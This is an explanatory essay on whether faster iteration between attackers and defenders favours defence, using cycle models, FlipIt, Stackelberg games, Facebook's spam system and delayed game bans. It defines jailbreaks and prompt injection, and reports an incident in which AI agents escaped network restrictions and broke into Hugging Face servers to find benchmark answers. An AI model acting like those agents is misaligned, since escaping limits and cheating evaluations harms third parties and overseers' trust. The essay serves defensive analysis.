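# Does Faster Iteration Between Attackers and Defenders Favour Defence in Deployed AI Systems?

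## How attackers and defenders take turns, and what speeding up can mean

Spam filters, malware detectors, payment-fraud systems and the safeguards on AI models all face attackers who adapt to them. A spammer rewrites messages that land in the junk folder, and a user whose chatbot refuses to help with a weapon rephrases the request. The defender adjusts, the attacker adjusts again, and the two keep taking turns for as long as the attack is worthwhile. Both have reasons to shorten their turns, and AI now helps both do so. Which side gains from faster turns matters for how companies release AI models. A company that believes speed favours defence can release a model with an imperfect safeguard and repair it as attacks come in, while one that doubts this has to get the safeguard right before release.

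Most of these defences rely on a classifier, a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam and not spam. The safety classifiers on AI models are smaller AI systems that check the model's inputs or outputs and block what looks harmful. A false positive is a harmless message, file, payment or request that the defence blocks, and the risk of these mistakes stops defenders from simply blocking more.

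Two kinds of attack are specific to AI models. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives help its safeguards should block. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes it as an attack by the system's own user. Prompt injection usually comes from someone else, who hides instructions in a web page, email or document so that an AI agent (a model that can browse, send email or take other actions) will read them and act against its user's wishes. NIST calls this form indirect because the attacker never has to interact with the agent directly.

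### Why the answer is not obvious

A defender who reacts within an hour suffers less than one who reacts within a week. But the attacker can speed up too, so we can conclude little from this about whether faster iteration favours defence.

Both sides sped up in a single incident in July 2026. OpenAI agents, running with reduced safeguards and looking for the solutions to a security benchmark, got past their network restrictions and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents took many thousands of actions. Hugging Face then used a language model to go through its logs, and reconstructed the attack in hours when it would have expected to take days. There is no common measure of how fast each side moves, according to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), so it is not yet possible to say which side sped up more.

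Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* They gave AI systems five pieces of software with flaws for which nobody had published a description or a fix, and asked for a working attack in some runs and a repair in others. Repair scored higher on two of the five pieces of software and attack on three. Three of the seven AI systems did better at repair and four at attack. The two tasks are marked differently (a repair must also leave the software working), so the size of any gap means little. But if AI gave one side a general advantage, that side should have scored higher each time, and neither side did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also leaves open which side benefits more, because many of the same capabilities serve both.

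### The four phases of the cycle

A standard description of how attackers and defenders take turns comes from *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011), which grew out of work defending Facebook against spam and stolen accounts. It divides this "adversarial cycle" into four phases.

Attack starts when the attacker launches something that the defender has not noticed. Detect starts when the defender notices it, and lasts while the defender prepares a response, for example by training a new classifier and loading it onto the servers. The attack keeps working throughout Detect. Defense starts when the response takes effect and the attack stops working. Mutate starts when the attacker realises this, which may take a while. The attacker then looks for a version that gets past the block, and launching it starts Attack again.

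Stein and colleagues describe the attacker as controlling the Attack and Detect phases, and the defender as controlling Defense and Mutate. Control here means having the upper hand, but the other side decides when the phase ends. Attack and Detect last until the defender notices and responds. Defense and Mutate last until the attacker notices the block and finds a way round it. The defender therefore wants Attack and Detect to be short and Defense and Mutate to be long, and the attacker wants the reverse.

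Moving quickly is only one way to achieve this. Better detection shortens Attack, and quicker deployment shortens Detect. A defender can lengthen Defense by hiding the block, for example by letting a suspected phishing account keep seeing its own messages while nobody else receives them. The defender can lengthen Mutate by basing the block on something that is hard to change, such as the network addresses a message comes from, which are harder for a sender to change than its wording. The variant cost is the resources an attacker needs to produce a new version that gets past the current defence, and it matters at least as much as speed.

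None of this ends the cycle for good. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) treats the loop of detection, evasion and retraining as a structural property of any defence that learns from examples, and not as a bug that better engineering would remove. A sensible aim for the defender is to make the cycle go badly for the attacker. One simple score for that is the exposure share, the fraction of a full cycle during which the attack works:

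exposure share = (Attack + Detect) ÷ (Attack + Detect + Defense + Mutate)

### Three meanings of "faster"

"Faster iteration" can mean that the defender responds sooner, that the attacker changes sooner, or that both do. Arguments about speed often switch between these meanings. As Zeltser points out in *The Adversarial Cycle of Computer Attacks and Defenses*, automation can speed up either side or both, because a defender can automate detection and an attacker can automate the Mutate step with malware that rewrites itself.

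An invented example shows how much depends on what "speeding up" means. Suppose Attack and Detect together last 8 hours, and Defense and Mutate together last 40. A full cycle then takes 48 hours, and the exposure share is 8/48, or 17%.

If the defender halves the 8 hours and nothing else changes, the share falls to 4/44, or 9%. If instead the attacker halves the 40 hours, it rises to 8/28, or 29%. If every phase halves, the share stays at 17% (4/24), but the same events happen twice as often.

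When only the defender speeds up, the gain is also less secure than it looks because of feedback, meaning what each side learns about the other from every attempt. A defender who blocks visibly and within minutes may give the attacker a quick and accurate test of each new version. In the example, if quicker feedback lets the attacker cut the other 40 hours to 20, the fraction returns to its starting value of 4/24 and the defender's whole gain disappears. Hiding the block from the attacker is therefore worth the effort.

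### Adding money

Exposure share doesn't measure whether the attacker wants to continue. Stein and colleagues hold that defenders destroy attacks by making them unprofitable, so the example also needs earnings and costs. Suppose the attacker earns 100 for every hour the attack works, and each new variant costs 500.

At the original speed, each cycle brings in 800 and the variant costs 500, leaving the attacker a profit of 300. If every phase takes half as long, the attack works for only 4 hours per cycle and brings in 400. The variant still costs 500, so the attacker loses 100 per cycle and the attack is no longer worth doing, even though the exposure share is unchanged. If the variant cost also drops to 100, each cycle earns 300 again, and there are twice as many cycles in the same time.

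| Case (invented figures) | Exposure share | Profit per cycle | Profit per 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed, variant costs 500 | 17% | 300 | 300 |
| Only the defender is faster | 9% | −100 | −109 |
| Only the attacker is faster | 29% | 300 | 514 |
| Both are faster, variant costs 500 | 17% | −100 | −200 |
| Both are faster, variant costs 100 | 17% | 300 | 600 |

The attacker's profit per hour is (rE − c)/L, where r is earnings per exposed hour, E is exposed hours per cycle, c is the cost of a variant and L is the length of the cycle. If every phase speeds up by a factor of k, E and L both shrink to 1/k of their original values, and profit per hour becomes (rE − kc)/L. Earnings per hour, averaged over the cycle, stay the same, but hourly spending on variants grows k times because the attacker has to buy a new one k times as often. With the figures above, the attacker breaks even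 at k = 1.6, a cycle of 30 hours, and loses money on any shorter cycle.

So under the formula, equal acceleration helps defence only if the cost of a variant falls by a smaller factor than the cycle time. If both halve, bringing the variant cost to 250, the attacker still makes 300 every 48 hours. If the variant cost falls by a larger factor than the cycle time, the attacker gains from the speed-up.

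AI makes this condition harder to meet because it greatly reduces the effort needed to adapt to an existing defence, as Bono (2026) argues in *The Adversarial Discount*. In 92 of 524 checks that Heldt and colleagues ran on software an AI defender was working on, the original attack had stopped working but another succeeded. Some checks may have been run on unfinished repairs, and the checks were not independent of one another, so this 18% is not a failure rate for finished patches. The result does suggest that stopping a known attack is often easier than stopping its variants.

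### When the two sides do not speed up equally

The assumption that every phase takes half as long is convenient but questionable, because people may do some of the defender's work, and they don't become twice as fast when their tools do.

When Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced a defensive system of AI agents, it warned that attackers with AI can already do in minutes the reconnaissance and flaw-hunting that used to take weeks (The Record, *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*). In September 2026 Dave Chismon, one of the agency's senior technologists, explained why defenders may struggle to match that pace. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his argument that an attacker's software gets a clear signal of success, because the break-in either works or fails. Defensive work often has no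 such signal. It also takes place on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off a company's staff as thoroughly as an intruder could, so a human has to weigh each action and answer for it.

In the invented example, suppose that 3 of the defender's 8 hours are human review that nobody can shorten, and that everything else in the cycle speeds up. At double speed, the attack works for 5.5 of every 25.5 hours, or 22% of the time. At ten times the speed, it works for 3.5 of every 7.5 hours, or 47%. The 3-hour review was a small part of the original two-day cycle, but at ten times the speed it accounts for most of the time the attack works. Defenders can remove the reviewer, but they then get more false positives and outages.

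Chismon is predicting what is likely to happen, and the record so far is better for defenders than his prediction. Martin notes that software makers issued patches at record rates in the months after the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned about frontier AI in June 2026, and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

### Hours of exposure or number of successes

The example also assumed that damage builds up at a constant rate. This understates the value of a quick response to attacks that spread from one account to the next, because they do more damage with each hour they run. For other attacks, the assumption overstates that value and makes equal acceleration look less harmful than it is.

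*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) shows how. It models the open flaws in a piece of software as a queue, which each flaw leaves when the defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. In their illustration, 5 new flaws appear per unit of time and attackers successfully exploit 2.06. Yun and colleagues then multiply the rates of new flaws, attacks and patching by four. The typical number of open flaws stays the same, which corresponds to an unchanged exposure share. But successful exploits rise to 8.24 per unit of time, because attackers still exploit about 41% of new flaws and four times as many appear. If patching stays at the old speed while the rest accelerates, exploits reach 13.23, more than six times the original figure.

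The right way to count depends on the attack. A spam campaign does damage roughly in proportion to how long it runs. A jailbreak that extracts one set of dangerous instructions does its damage on the first success, so closing it in half the time does not halve the damage. Against the second kind of attacker, a defender who only keeps pace will see more successful attacks each month, unless the accumulating expense of new variants leads the attacker to stop.

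## Two mathematical models of who gains from moving faster

The exposure-share example fixed each side's speed in advance, but real attackers and defenders choose their speed in response to each other. In FlipIt, a game from computer security, each side can move more often, but every move deducts from its score. In a newer model from machine learning, relative speed determines which side must commit first.

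### FlipIt: paying for every move

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes a game in which a defender and an attacker fight over one resource, such as a password or a server. Three of the four researchers worked at RSA, a security company that had suffered the kind of break-in the game describes.

Each player has a button. Pressing it incurs a penalty and immediately gives that player control of the resource until the other player presses. A press might represent a password reset by the defender or a new break-in by the attacker. Neither player sees the other's presses, so a player can find out who held the resource only by pressing. A player's payoff is the fraction of time in control minus the average penalty per unit of time.

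In the simplest version, each player moves at regular intervals, starting at a random moment so that the other can't predict the schedule. Let a0 be the defender's rate (moves per unit of time) and a1 the attacker's, and let k0 and k1 be their costs per move. Costs are in units of time, so a move with a cost of 2 cancels the benefit of two units of time in control.

Suppose the defender moves at least as often as the attacker. Between two defender moves the attacker then moves at most once, and does so with probability a1/a0. That move falls at a random point in the interval, so on average it wins half of it. The attacker therefore controls the resource for a1/(2a0) of the time, and the payoffs are:

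defender: 1 − a1/(2a0) − k0·a0

attacker: a1/(2a0) − k1·a1

### Where the speeds settle

An equilibrium is a pair of rates at which neither player gains by changing speed alone. When the defender has the lower cost per move (k0 < k1), the attacker's payoff is a1 × (1/(2a0) − k1), where the bracket is the profit per move. The attacker gains by moving more often if the bracket is positive and by stopping if it is negative. A low but positive rate is therefore stable for the attacker only when the bracket is zero, which gives a0 = 1/(2k1).

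The defender should speed up until the control gained from a slightly higher rate, a1/(2a0²), equals its cost, k0. This gives a1 = 2k0·a0², and substituting for a0 gives a1 = k0/(2k1²). The attacker then holds the resource for a fraction k0/(2k1) of the time, so the division of control depends only on the ratio of the two costs.

| Cost per move (defender, attacker) | Moves per unit of time (defender, attacker) | Defender's time in control | Payoff (defender, attacker) |
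|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0.25, 0.125 | 75% | 0.5, 0 |
| 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.25 | 75% | 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 0, 0 |
| 0.5, 2 | 0.25, 0.0625 | 87.5% | 0.75, 0 |
| 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.5 | 25% | 0, 0.5 |

Halving both costs doubles both rates and leaves the defender's share at 75%. Halving only the attacker's cost lowers that share to 50%, even though the defender's rate still doubles. Halving only the defender's cost raises it to 87.5% because the attacker slows down, while the defender's rate stays the same.

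Speed alone is therefore a poor guide to who is winning. In both the second and third rows the defender makes 0.5 moves per unit of time, twice the original rate, but one has lost no time in control and the other has lost a third of it. The outcome depends on whose moves became cheaper, and by how much. This is why van Dijk and colleagues favoured virtual machines, which an operator can rebuild from a clean copy much more cheaply than a physical server.

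### Announced speeds and feedback

The defender can do better than this equilibrium by committing openly to a rate just above 1/(2k1). Each attacker move then costs more than it gains on average, so a rational attacker doesn't attack. With move costs of 1 for the defender and 2 for the attacker, that rate is just above 0.25, almost the same as the defender's equilibrium rate. The defender now holds the resource all the time, and its payoff rises from 0.5 to almost 0.75.

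The commitment has to be believable. Once the attacker has left, the defender is tempted to save money by slowing down, and an attacker who expects this has no reason to leave. If the attacker knows the defender's rate, van Dijk and colleagues show that deterrence is the defender's best policy as long as the attacker's moves cost more than about 54% of what the defender's cost, so it can be the best policy even when the attacker's moves are cheaper.

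So far, neither player learns anything useful during the game, but real attackers often do. Someone with a stolen password can test whether it still works, and someone attempting a jailbreak sees a refusal at once. The paper therefore also covers an attacker who learns, with each move, exactly when the defender last moved.

A regular schedule works badly against this attacker, who can work it out, move right after each defender move and hold the resource almost all the time. The defender can still drive the attacker out, but only by moving at a rate above 1/k1. This is twice the previous threshold because a well-timed move gives the attacker the whole interval until the defender's next move, while a blind one gives half of it on average. If a move costs the defender 1 and the attacker 2, the attacker's feedback cuts the defender's best payoff from a regular schedule by a third, from almost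 0.75 to about 0.5.

The defender can recover some of the loss by moving at random times. If the gaps between defender moves follow an exponential distribution, knowing when the defender last moved doesn't help the attacker predict the next move. When the two sides' moves cost the same, this raises the defender's payoff from about zero to 0.13. In simulations, the defender did better still by waiting for a fixed period after each move and then for a random one. When the attacker's moves cost twice as much as the defender's, this gave a payoff of 0.72, compared with 0.5 for purely random gaps.

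This advice doesn't hold in every version of the game. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) models a game with several targets, strict limits on each side's resources, and an attacker who sees everything the defender does. In that game, defending at regular intervals and attacking at random times are best responses to each other.

Feedback should help defenders too, and van Dijk and colleagues recommended close monitoring for that reason. They conjectured, but didn't prove, that a defender who learns during play can do better against a learning attacker than a defender who doesn't. *QFlip* (2019) studied the general problem of adapting during play, using a player that learns when to move by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and repeating those that work well.

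### Leaders, followers and the speed of updates

Players in FlipIt decide only when to move. A spammer also decides what to write, and a filter's operator also decides what to block. Research on strategic classification covers this kind of choice. It examines how people change what a classifier sees to get the result they want, such as when loan applicants open extra credit cards to raise their credit scores.

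The usual model is a Stackelberg game, in which one player (the leader) commits to an action and the other (the follower) sees it and responds. The leader chooses with that response in mind. Earlier work assumed that whoever runs the classifier leads. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) showed that the side that updates less often leads.

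They illustrate this with spam. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers can tailor their messages to it. The operator therefore leads, and has to choose a filter that will still work once spammers have adapted. If the operator instead retrains the filter every couple of hours and spammers rewrite their messages once a week, the clicks a new message gets that week depend mostly on how the retrained filter treats it, and hardly at all on the filter that was running when the spammer wrote it. The spammer then leads, because the spammer has to anticipate the filter's reaction.

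"Leading" here means only committing first and does not imply an advantage. Zrnic and colleagues prove that if the gap in update speeds is large enough and both sides learn sensibly from results, play settles at the equilibrium in which the slower side leads. An operator with enough computing power can therefore pick the order of play by choosing how often to retrain.

They also find, more surprisingly, that both sides can be better off when the people being classified lead. A one-variable version of their linear regression example shows why. A lender predicts an outcome from a score, and each extra point of honest score goes with one extra point of outcome on average. Applicants want the highest possible prediction and can inflate their scores by up to 2 points without changing their real outcomes. The lender chooses a weight w and predicts w times the score.

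If the lender leads, applicants will inflate their scores by the full 2 points whatever the weight w. With honest scores that have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the lender's avoidable loss is ½[(1 − w)² + (2w)²]. This is smallest at w = 0.2, where the loss is 0.4. At that weight the lender mostly ignores the score, so 2 points of inflation raise an applicant's prediction by only 0.4.

If the applicants lead, they choose inflation m knowing the lender will respond with w = 1/(1 + m²). Their gain is m/(1 + m²), which is largest at m = 1. They hold back because more inflation would make the lender trust the score less. This leaves both sides better off, with less cheating. The weight is now 0.5, the applicants gain 0.5, and the lender's avoidable loss falls to 0.25.

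The result depends on some convenient features of the example. If applicants could inflate their scores by at most 1 point, the order of play would make no difference. The lender's formula also has no constant term, so the lender can't simply subtract the same inflation from everyone's score. But Zrnic and colleagues also prove that in a logistic regression model (a standard method for sorting cases into two classes), neither side does worse when the applicants lead, and in simulations both sides did strictly better under some settings.

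### When the agents are malicious

Loan applicants hold back because they benefit from the lender's trust, but an attacker who only wants to do damage has no such reason. Zrnic and colleagues note that following is never worse than leading in a zero-sum game, where one side gains exactly what the other loses. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, the player who sees the other's choice before choosing always wins.

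Faster retraining therefore still helps the defender against a purely destructive attacker, but the attacker has just as much reason to be faster. The two sides no longer share a benefit, and they compete to move second.

In FlipIt, by contrast, the defender gained by committing first, because the game is not zero-sum. Both players spend money on moves, and an open commitment can spare them an expensive contest. Both can gain even when the attacker is the one who commits. If a move costs the defender 1 and the attacker 2, an attacker who commits to a rate of 1/32 gets a payoff of 1/16, and the defender, responding with a rate of 1/8, gets 0.75. At equilibrium, the attacker gets 0 and the defender 0.5. Most attackers on deployed systems probably fall between the zero-sum case and FlipIt. A spammer pays for new variants and can be priced out, but someone who wants one set of dangerous instructions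 may care very little about what the attempt costs.

### Speeds, motives and numbers of attackers

Zrnic and colleagues let the operator choose a speed but fix everyone else's. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic. If both sides preferred to lead, they note, each might keep slowing down to become the leader. With AI, the same model may also speed up both sides. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a company that releases an AI model which both attackers and defenders use to find software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a working attack, or work backwards from the patch.

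An equal cut in both sides' costs leaves the division of control unchanged in FlipIt. An equal improvement in capability doesn't help the defender in Landolt and colleagues' model and can do harm, because the attacker's route is shorter and a better AI model doesn't make users install patches any sooner. The defender does benefit from being more capable than the attacker, and the company can create that advantage by giving defenders the AI model first. Landolt and colleagues assume a zero-sum game with an attacker who ignores costs, so their estimates of harm are upper bounds.

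FlipIt also assumes that each side knows the other's costs. A real defender has to infer what attackers want from what they do, and a patient attacker can exploit this by making a few bad moves now to mislead the defender. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, found that the faster a defender acts on each observation, the stronger the attacker's incentive to deceive it. They propose that the defender deliberately wait before using what it sees. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an attacker values the next round at a fraction γ of the present one, and the defender waits D rounds, then deception can gain the attacker at most γ^D/(1 − γ).

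A delay of 5 rounds keeps that gain below 0.1 for an impatient attacker with γ = 0.5, but a patient attacker with γ = 0.9 requires a delay of 44 rounds. This is a reason not to learn from attacks as fast as possible, but not necessarily a reason to delay blocking them. An email provider could delete a suspicious message immediately and still keep it out of the training data for a month.

Many attackers cause further problems for both models. In FlipIt, a defender with a move cost of 1 can deter an attacker whose moves cost 2 by moving slightly more than 0.25 times per unit of time. If a second attacker's moves cost only 0.2, deterring that attacker takes more than 2.5 moves per unit of time, so the defender would spend over 2.5 to protect something worth 1. Attackers with low move costs are common wherever people share methods, since a jailbreak posted online takes the next user almost no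 effort to try.

In the lending example, applicants reach the good outcome only if they hold back collectively. A single applicant is too small to affect the lender's formula and gains by inflating as much as possible. Rival spammers are unlikely to manage the coordination this requires. Later versions of FlipIt deal with parts of this problem. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extends the game to several resources, and *PoolFlip* (2025) uses a varied population of learned attack and defence strategies.

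### When lessons last

The most important omission for this question is lasting learning. In FlipIt, every move succeeds completely, and later contests are no different from earlier ones. In practice, patches often miss variants of the attack they stop, as Heldt and colleagues saw, and attackers remember what they learned from earlier attacks.

*Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD* (Jones, Outkin and colleagues, 2015) added the attacker's memory. In its game, an attack takes a random amount of time, but tends to take less once the attacker has succeeded before. The defender can make a basic move that retakes the resource, or a stronger one that also makes the attacker's knowledge useless, for instance by changing a secret detail of the system. For a defender trying to deter attacks, the paper found that the best frequency for the stronger move can jump from never to as often as possible.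 Moderate acceleration may then be the worst choice, because the defender spends resources on extra moves without deterring the attacker.

The defender's memory of past attack moves has a larger effect. *Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks* (Valizadeh and van Dijk, 2019) models a defender whose chance of stopping the next move rises with n, the number of attack moves already observed. If that chance levels off below 100%, the attacker reaches the goal in a manageable time. If the chance of missing a move falls at least as fast as 1/n², an attacker with limited time has a negligible chance of reaching a distant goal.

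As a simplified example, suppose the defender observes every one of a million attempts. With a constant miss rate of 5%, about 50,000 get through. If the miss rate on the nth attempt is 1/n, about 14 get through, and if it is 1/n², fewer than 2 do. In the last two cases, faster cycles favour the defender, because most of the successes come early and the defender keeps what it has learned. But the attacker can look for a different method, against which the defender learns slowly or starts learning too late, and Valizadeh and van Dijk conclude that one such method is enough.

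Whether the defender can ever block every attack depends on how many attacks are possible. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, assume that every remaining attack has at least some minimum chance of discovery in each round, that repairs work, and that later updates don't undo them. If the number of possible attacks is finite, the defender eventually blocks them all. For 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of discovery per round, their formula gives at least a 95% chance of blocking them all within 991 rounds. Shorter rounds let the defender finish sooner.

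If new attacks keep becoming possible, for example because a model accepts longer inputs or gains new tools, the defender still blocks each attack eventually, but there may never be a time when all of them are blocked. The assumption that repairs last is also hard to meet for AI models, because further training can weaken existing safeguards.

Majumdar and Chavan also distinguish between spending on finding flaws before attackers do and spending on repairing them after an attack. In their numerical experiments, faster repair could shorten a compromise without making one less likely. Shorter compromises help against an attacker who needs continuing access, as in FlipIt, but not against a jailbreak that only has to work once.

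## Spam filters at Facebook and in email

A spam campaign has to keep running to earn money, so cutting it short should hurt the spammer. Stein and colleagues built the Facebook Immune System around that idea. In March 2011 it checked everything users did on the site, running 25 billion checks a day and 650,000 a second at peak.

### A filter that never restarts

About a fifth of the actions the system checked were writes, such as posting a comment or sending a message, and the rest were reads. For each action, it gathered features such as the sender's network address or how often people had posted the same link in the past hour. Classifiers turned these features into scores, and rules written by Facebook's analysts used the scores to choose a response, such as blocking the action, asking for proof of identity or disabling the account. If the user had to wait for the result, the system kept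 the delay under 50 milliseconds.

At first, engineers had to write each new feature into the classifiers' code, review it, test it and send it to thousands of machines, which slowed the response to every new attack. So they designed a small programming language for features and rules. The classifiers could load anything written in it, and any new model, without restarting. A fix delivered this way is a central update, which protects every user as soon as the operator deploys it, with nothing for users to install.

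Quick updates are of little use if the defender doesn't know about the attack, and Facebook relied heavily on its users to detect spam. Some clicked a button to report it, and others flagged it unintentionally by deleting a post or rejecting a friend request. Attackers have much less control over these reactions than over what they send. The reactions also help keep down the label delay, the time between an event and the defender learning whether it was an attack. Attackers tried to manipulate the reports, so Facebook limited how many each person could make and tracked how reliable each reporter was.

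Even this system used some slow features. Simple counts were up to date within 15 milliseconds, and more complex facts about links and network addresses within 10 seconds. Features that needed a full day of data, such as the number of different people who had posted a link, could be a day old. The quick counts shorten the Attack phase. Stein and colleagues kept the slow features because attackers find them harder to adapt to, which lengthens the Mutate phase.

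### One attack, hour by hour

Stein and colleagues plot the number of messages sent each hour in one coordinated phishing attack, on an axis that runs to 25,000. At hour 0, the attacker uses a few accounts to send links to a fake page that asks for a Facebook password. The attacker then takes over the accounts of recipients who enter their passwords and uses those accounts to send more messages. Within a couple of hours, the attack is growing exponentially.

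The system detects the attack in hour 8 and responds at once. It then improves the response and returns the stolen accounts to their owners, and the volume falls as the attacker runs out of accounts to send from.

Nearly all of the uncontrolled growth came before detection, so earlier detection would have prevented a lot of it and faster deployment only a little. If the number of stolen accounts had doubled every two hours (an invented rate), detection two hours earlier, in hour 6, would have halved the peak number the attacker held. By contrast, if a spam campaign sends messages at a constant rate for 8 hours, stopping it two hours earlier prevents only a quarter of them.

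This is a single attack, chosen by Facebook's own staff, and the plot can't show how large it would have become without a response.

### When a rough filter today beats a better one tomorrow

Stein and colleagues argue that speed can matter more than accuracy because attacks can grow this fast. They write that a 2% false-positive rate today on an attack that affects 1,000 users is better than a 1% rate tomorrow, when the same attack affects 100,000.

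A false-positive rate is normally the share of harmless items that a filter blocks. The number of harmless items depends on how widely the filter applies, not on the size of the attack. The comparison looks one-sided if the percentages instead apply to the people the attack reaches, since 2% of 1,000 is 20 mistakes and 1% of 100,000 is 1,000.

Suppose the rough filter stops the attack completely and checks N harmless messages before a better one replaces it the next day. It wrongly blocks 0.02N messages and protects 99,000 users. Let f be the cost of one wrongly blocked message and h the harm to one user the attack reaches. Ignoring any mistakes the better filter makes later, acting today is the right choice if:

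0.02 × N × f < 99,000 × h

If the two harms are equal, N has to be below about 5 million. Facebook handled about 5 billion writes a day, so a 2% error rate on all of them would have blocked 100 million harmless actions a day. The argument for speed therefore holds only for a narrow filter. Facebook's rules could be this narrow. A sample rule in the paper covers only messages that contain a link, and acts only if two separate classifiers give high scores. It then moves the message to the spam folder, where the recipient can still find it.

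The argument also depends on how fast the attack grows. An attack that grows from 1,000 users to 100,000 in a day doubles about every 3.6 hours. If the attack would have reached only 2,000 users by the next day, the limit on N falls from about 5 million to 50,000.

The relative harm of the two kinds of mistake matters just as much. In its experiments on email, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) sets the penalty for blocking an honest message at 10, 100 or 1,000 times the penalty for letting a spam message through. At a ratio of 10, N must stay below 495,000, and at a ratio of 1,000, below 5,000. The ratio for phishing should be lower, because a stolen account is much worse than an unwanted advertisement.

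Waiting may not even produce a better filter. Stein and colleagues point out that the attack keeps changing while engineers refine their model, so its training examples become less relevant. Facebook could also measure the classifier's mistakes after deployment. For a small group of users, it did not act on the labels and checked, for instance, whether these users rejected the friend requests that the classifier had labelled as unwanted.

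### Cheap and expensive features

One phishing attack shows why Facebook preferred features that are hard for attackers to change. The phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines from stolen accounts. Filters based on wording and high volume caught these messages easily. The phishers responded by breaking up the text with punctuation, formatting code and images, and by spreading the messages across different parts of the site.

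Facebook then used spam reports, signs of the disguise, and the network (IP) addresses the messages came from to detect them. To get past the address checks, the phishers had to send from many places at once, using botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and proxies (which relay traffic so that it appears to come from somewhere else). Stein and colleagues report that Facebook's response defeated the attack, although similar ones kept appearing.

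The slides *Protecting the Graph* (Stein, 2011) sum up the attacker's prices: "Domains & URLs are cheap. Text is cheaper!" In the earlier invented example, the attacker earned 100 an hour and paid 500 per version, so a four-hour response was enough to make the attack lose money. If rewording a message costs only 1, the attacker recovers that in 36 seconds, and even a response within minutes leaves the attack profitable.

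However, a feature that is hard for attackers to change can become easy to change. An attacker who already has a botnet can reuse it for the next campaign, and the slides list botnets among attackers' usual resources. Malware on a victim's computer avoids the problem because its messages come from the victim's normal address. Stein and colleagues found that reports from the victim's friends worked best against malware.

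Tests meant to stop automated attacks had a similar weakness. The Koobface malware copied Facebook's picture puzzles onto the victim's screen and warned that the computer would shut down unless the victim solved them. Many victims did, and Koobface sent their answers back to Facebook.

### Hiding the response

Stein and colleagues mention hiding a suspected phisher's messages from everyone except the sender, and also interfering with attackers' "canaries", the tests attackers use to check whether an attack still works.

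DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues (2018), in *Following Their Footsteps*, tested whether hiding a response helps defenders on Instagram, which Facebook owns. They studied five businesses that sold likes and followers. Customers handed over their passwords, and the businesses used their accounts to like and follow other people. Three of the five together earned an estimated $1 million or more a month.

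In controlled experiments, the researchers blocked some of these actions immediately and let others go through, then removed them a day later. Immediate blocking quickly led the businesses to change their methods, while delayed removal was much more likely to bring no reaction. This is probably because the software can detect immediately that an action was blocked, but gets no such signal when a follow disappears the next day. Two of the five researchers worked at Facebook, but the result is easier to believe because it reflects badly on immediate blocking, the more obvious defence.

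The two methods of hiding allow different amounts of harm. A message that only its sender can see does no harm while the sender is fooled. A fake follow left up for a day has its intended effect during that day, so the defender accepts more exposure now to gain more time before the attacker adapts.

In the earlier example, where an attack works for 8 hours and then fails for 40, each hour of deliberate delay raises the exposure share unless it adds at least 5 hours to the time the attack fails. A 4-hour delay, for instance, lowers the share only if the attack then fails for more than 60 hours instead of 40.

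### Delayed bans in online games

Game companies regularly face this choice. Some cheating programs aim a player's weapon automatically, which spoils the match for everyone else. If the company wants the cheater to believe that the program still works, it usually has to let the cheater keep playing.

Riot Games, which makes the shooting game Valorant, often spots a cheater immediately but deliberately waits before issuing the ban, as Chavez explains in *Vanguard x VALORANT*. If bans were instant, a cheat developer could change one part of the cheat, open a new account, see whether a ban followed, and repeat until they knew what Riot was detecting. The delay slows each test, so Riot's detection methods last longer. The same reasoning applies to the FlipIt attacker who, with each move, learns when the defender last moved.

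Koskinas reports in *Vanguard hits new 'Bans-Per-Second' record* that the median cheater in 2024 finished only 6 games before being banned. He had earlier described the same policy of deliberately delaying bans for League of Legends, another Riot game, in */dev*, under the screen name mirageofpenguins. A new anti-cheat system there had cut the number of games cheaters played before a ban from more than 45 to fewer than 10, and most of the remaining delay was deliberate. Riot therefore detects cheating as fast as it can and delays only the ban, which is the part cheaters see.

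Because of the delay, honest players lose ranking points to cheaters, and Riot planned to give those points back after each ban. Koskinas also says that when bans are quick, cheaters expect to last only a few games and so cheat as blatantly as they can. Each game they play therefore causes more harm, which the exposure share doesn't measure.

Valve, which runs the game store Steam, also delays bans but has explained itself less fully. It gives game developers an option to delay a ban under default rules. Valve's chief executive, Gabe Newell, described one detection method in a statement quoted in Techdirt's *Valve* (2014). Some paid cheats contacted a server to confirm that the customer had paid. Valve looked for traces of this contact on players' computers and marked players who had them for a future ban.

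The method caught 570 cheaters and worked for 13 days before the cheat makers found a way around it. Newell said Valve aimed to make cheats cost more than they earn, which is also how Stein and colleagues describe defeating an attack. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Gabe Newell Responds To Valve Anti-Cheat Spying Rumours* reports that he disclosed the method only because it had stopped working.

Newell's statement explains the secrecy but not the delay. According to a second-hand account, eTeknix's *Valve Report Issuing 95,000 Bans In Just 7 Days*, Valve waits because more people will use a cheat that seems undetected, so a later wave of bans catches more of them. Riot gives a different reason. Waiting can leave a game with more cheaters until the bans arrive. Valve doesn't always wait. CSDelta, a website about the game Counter-Strike 2, describes a Valve system introduced in 2023 that can ban players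 in the middle of a match.

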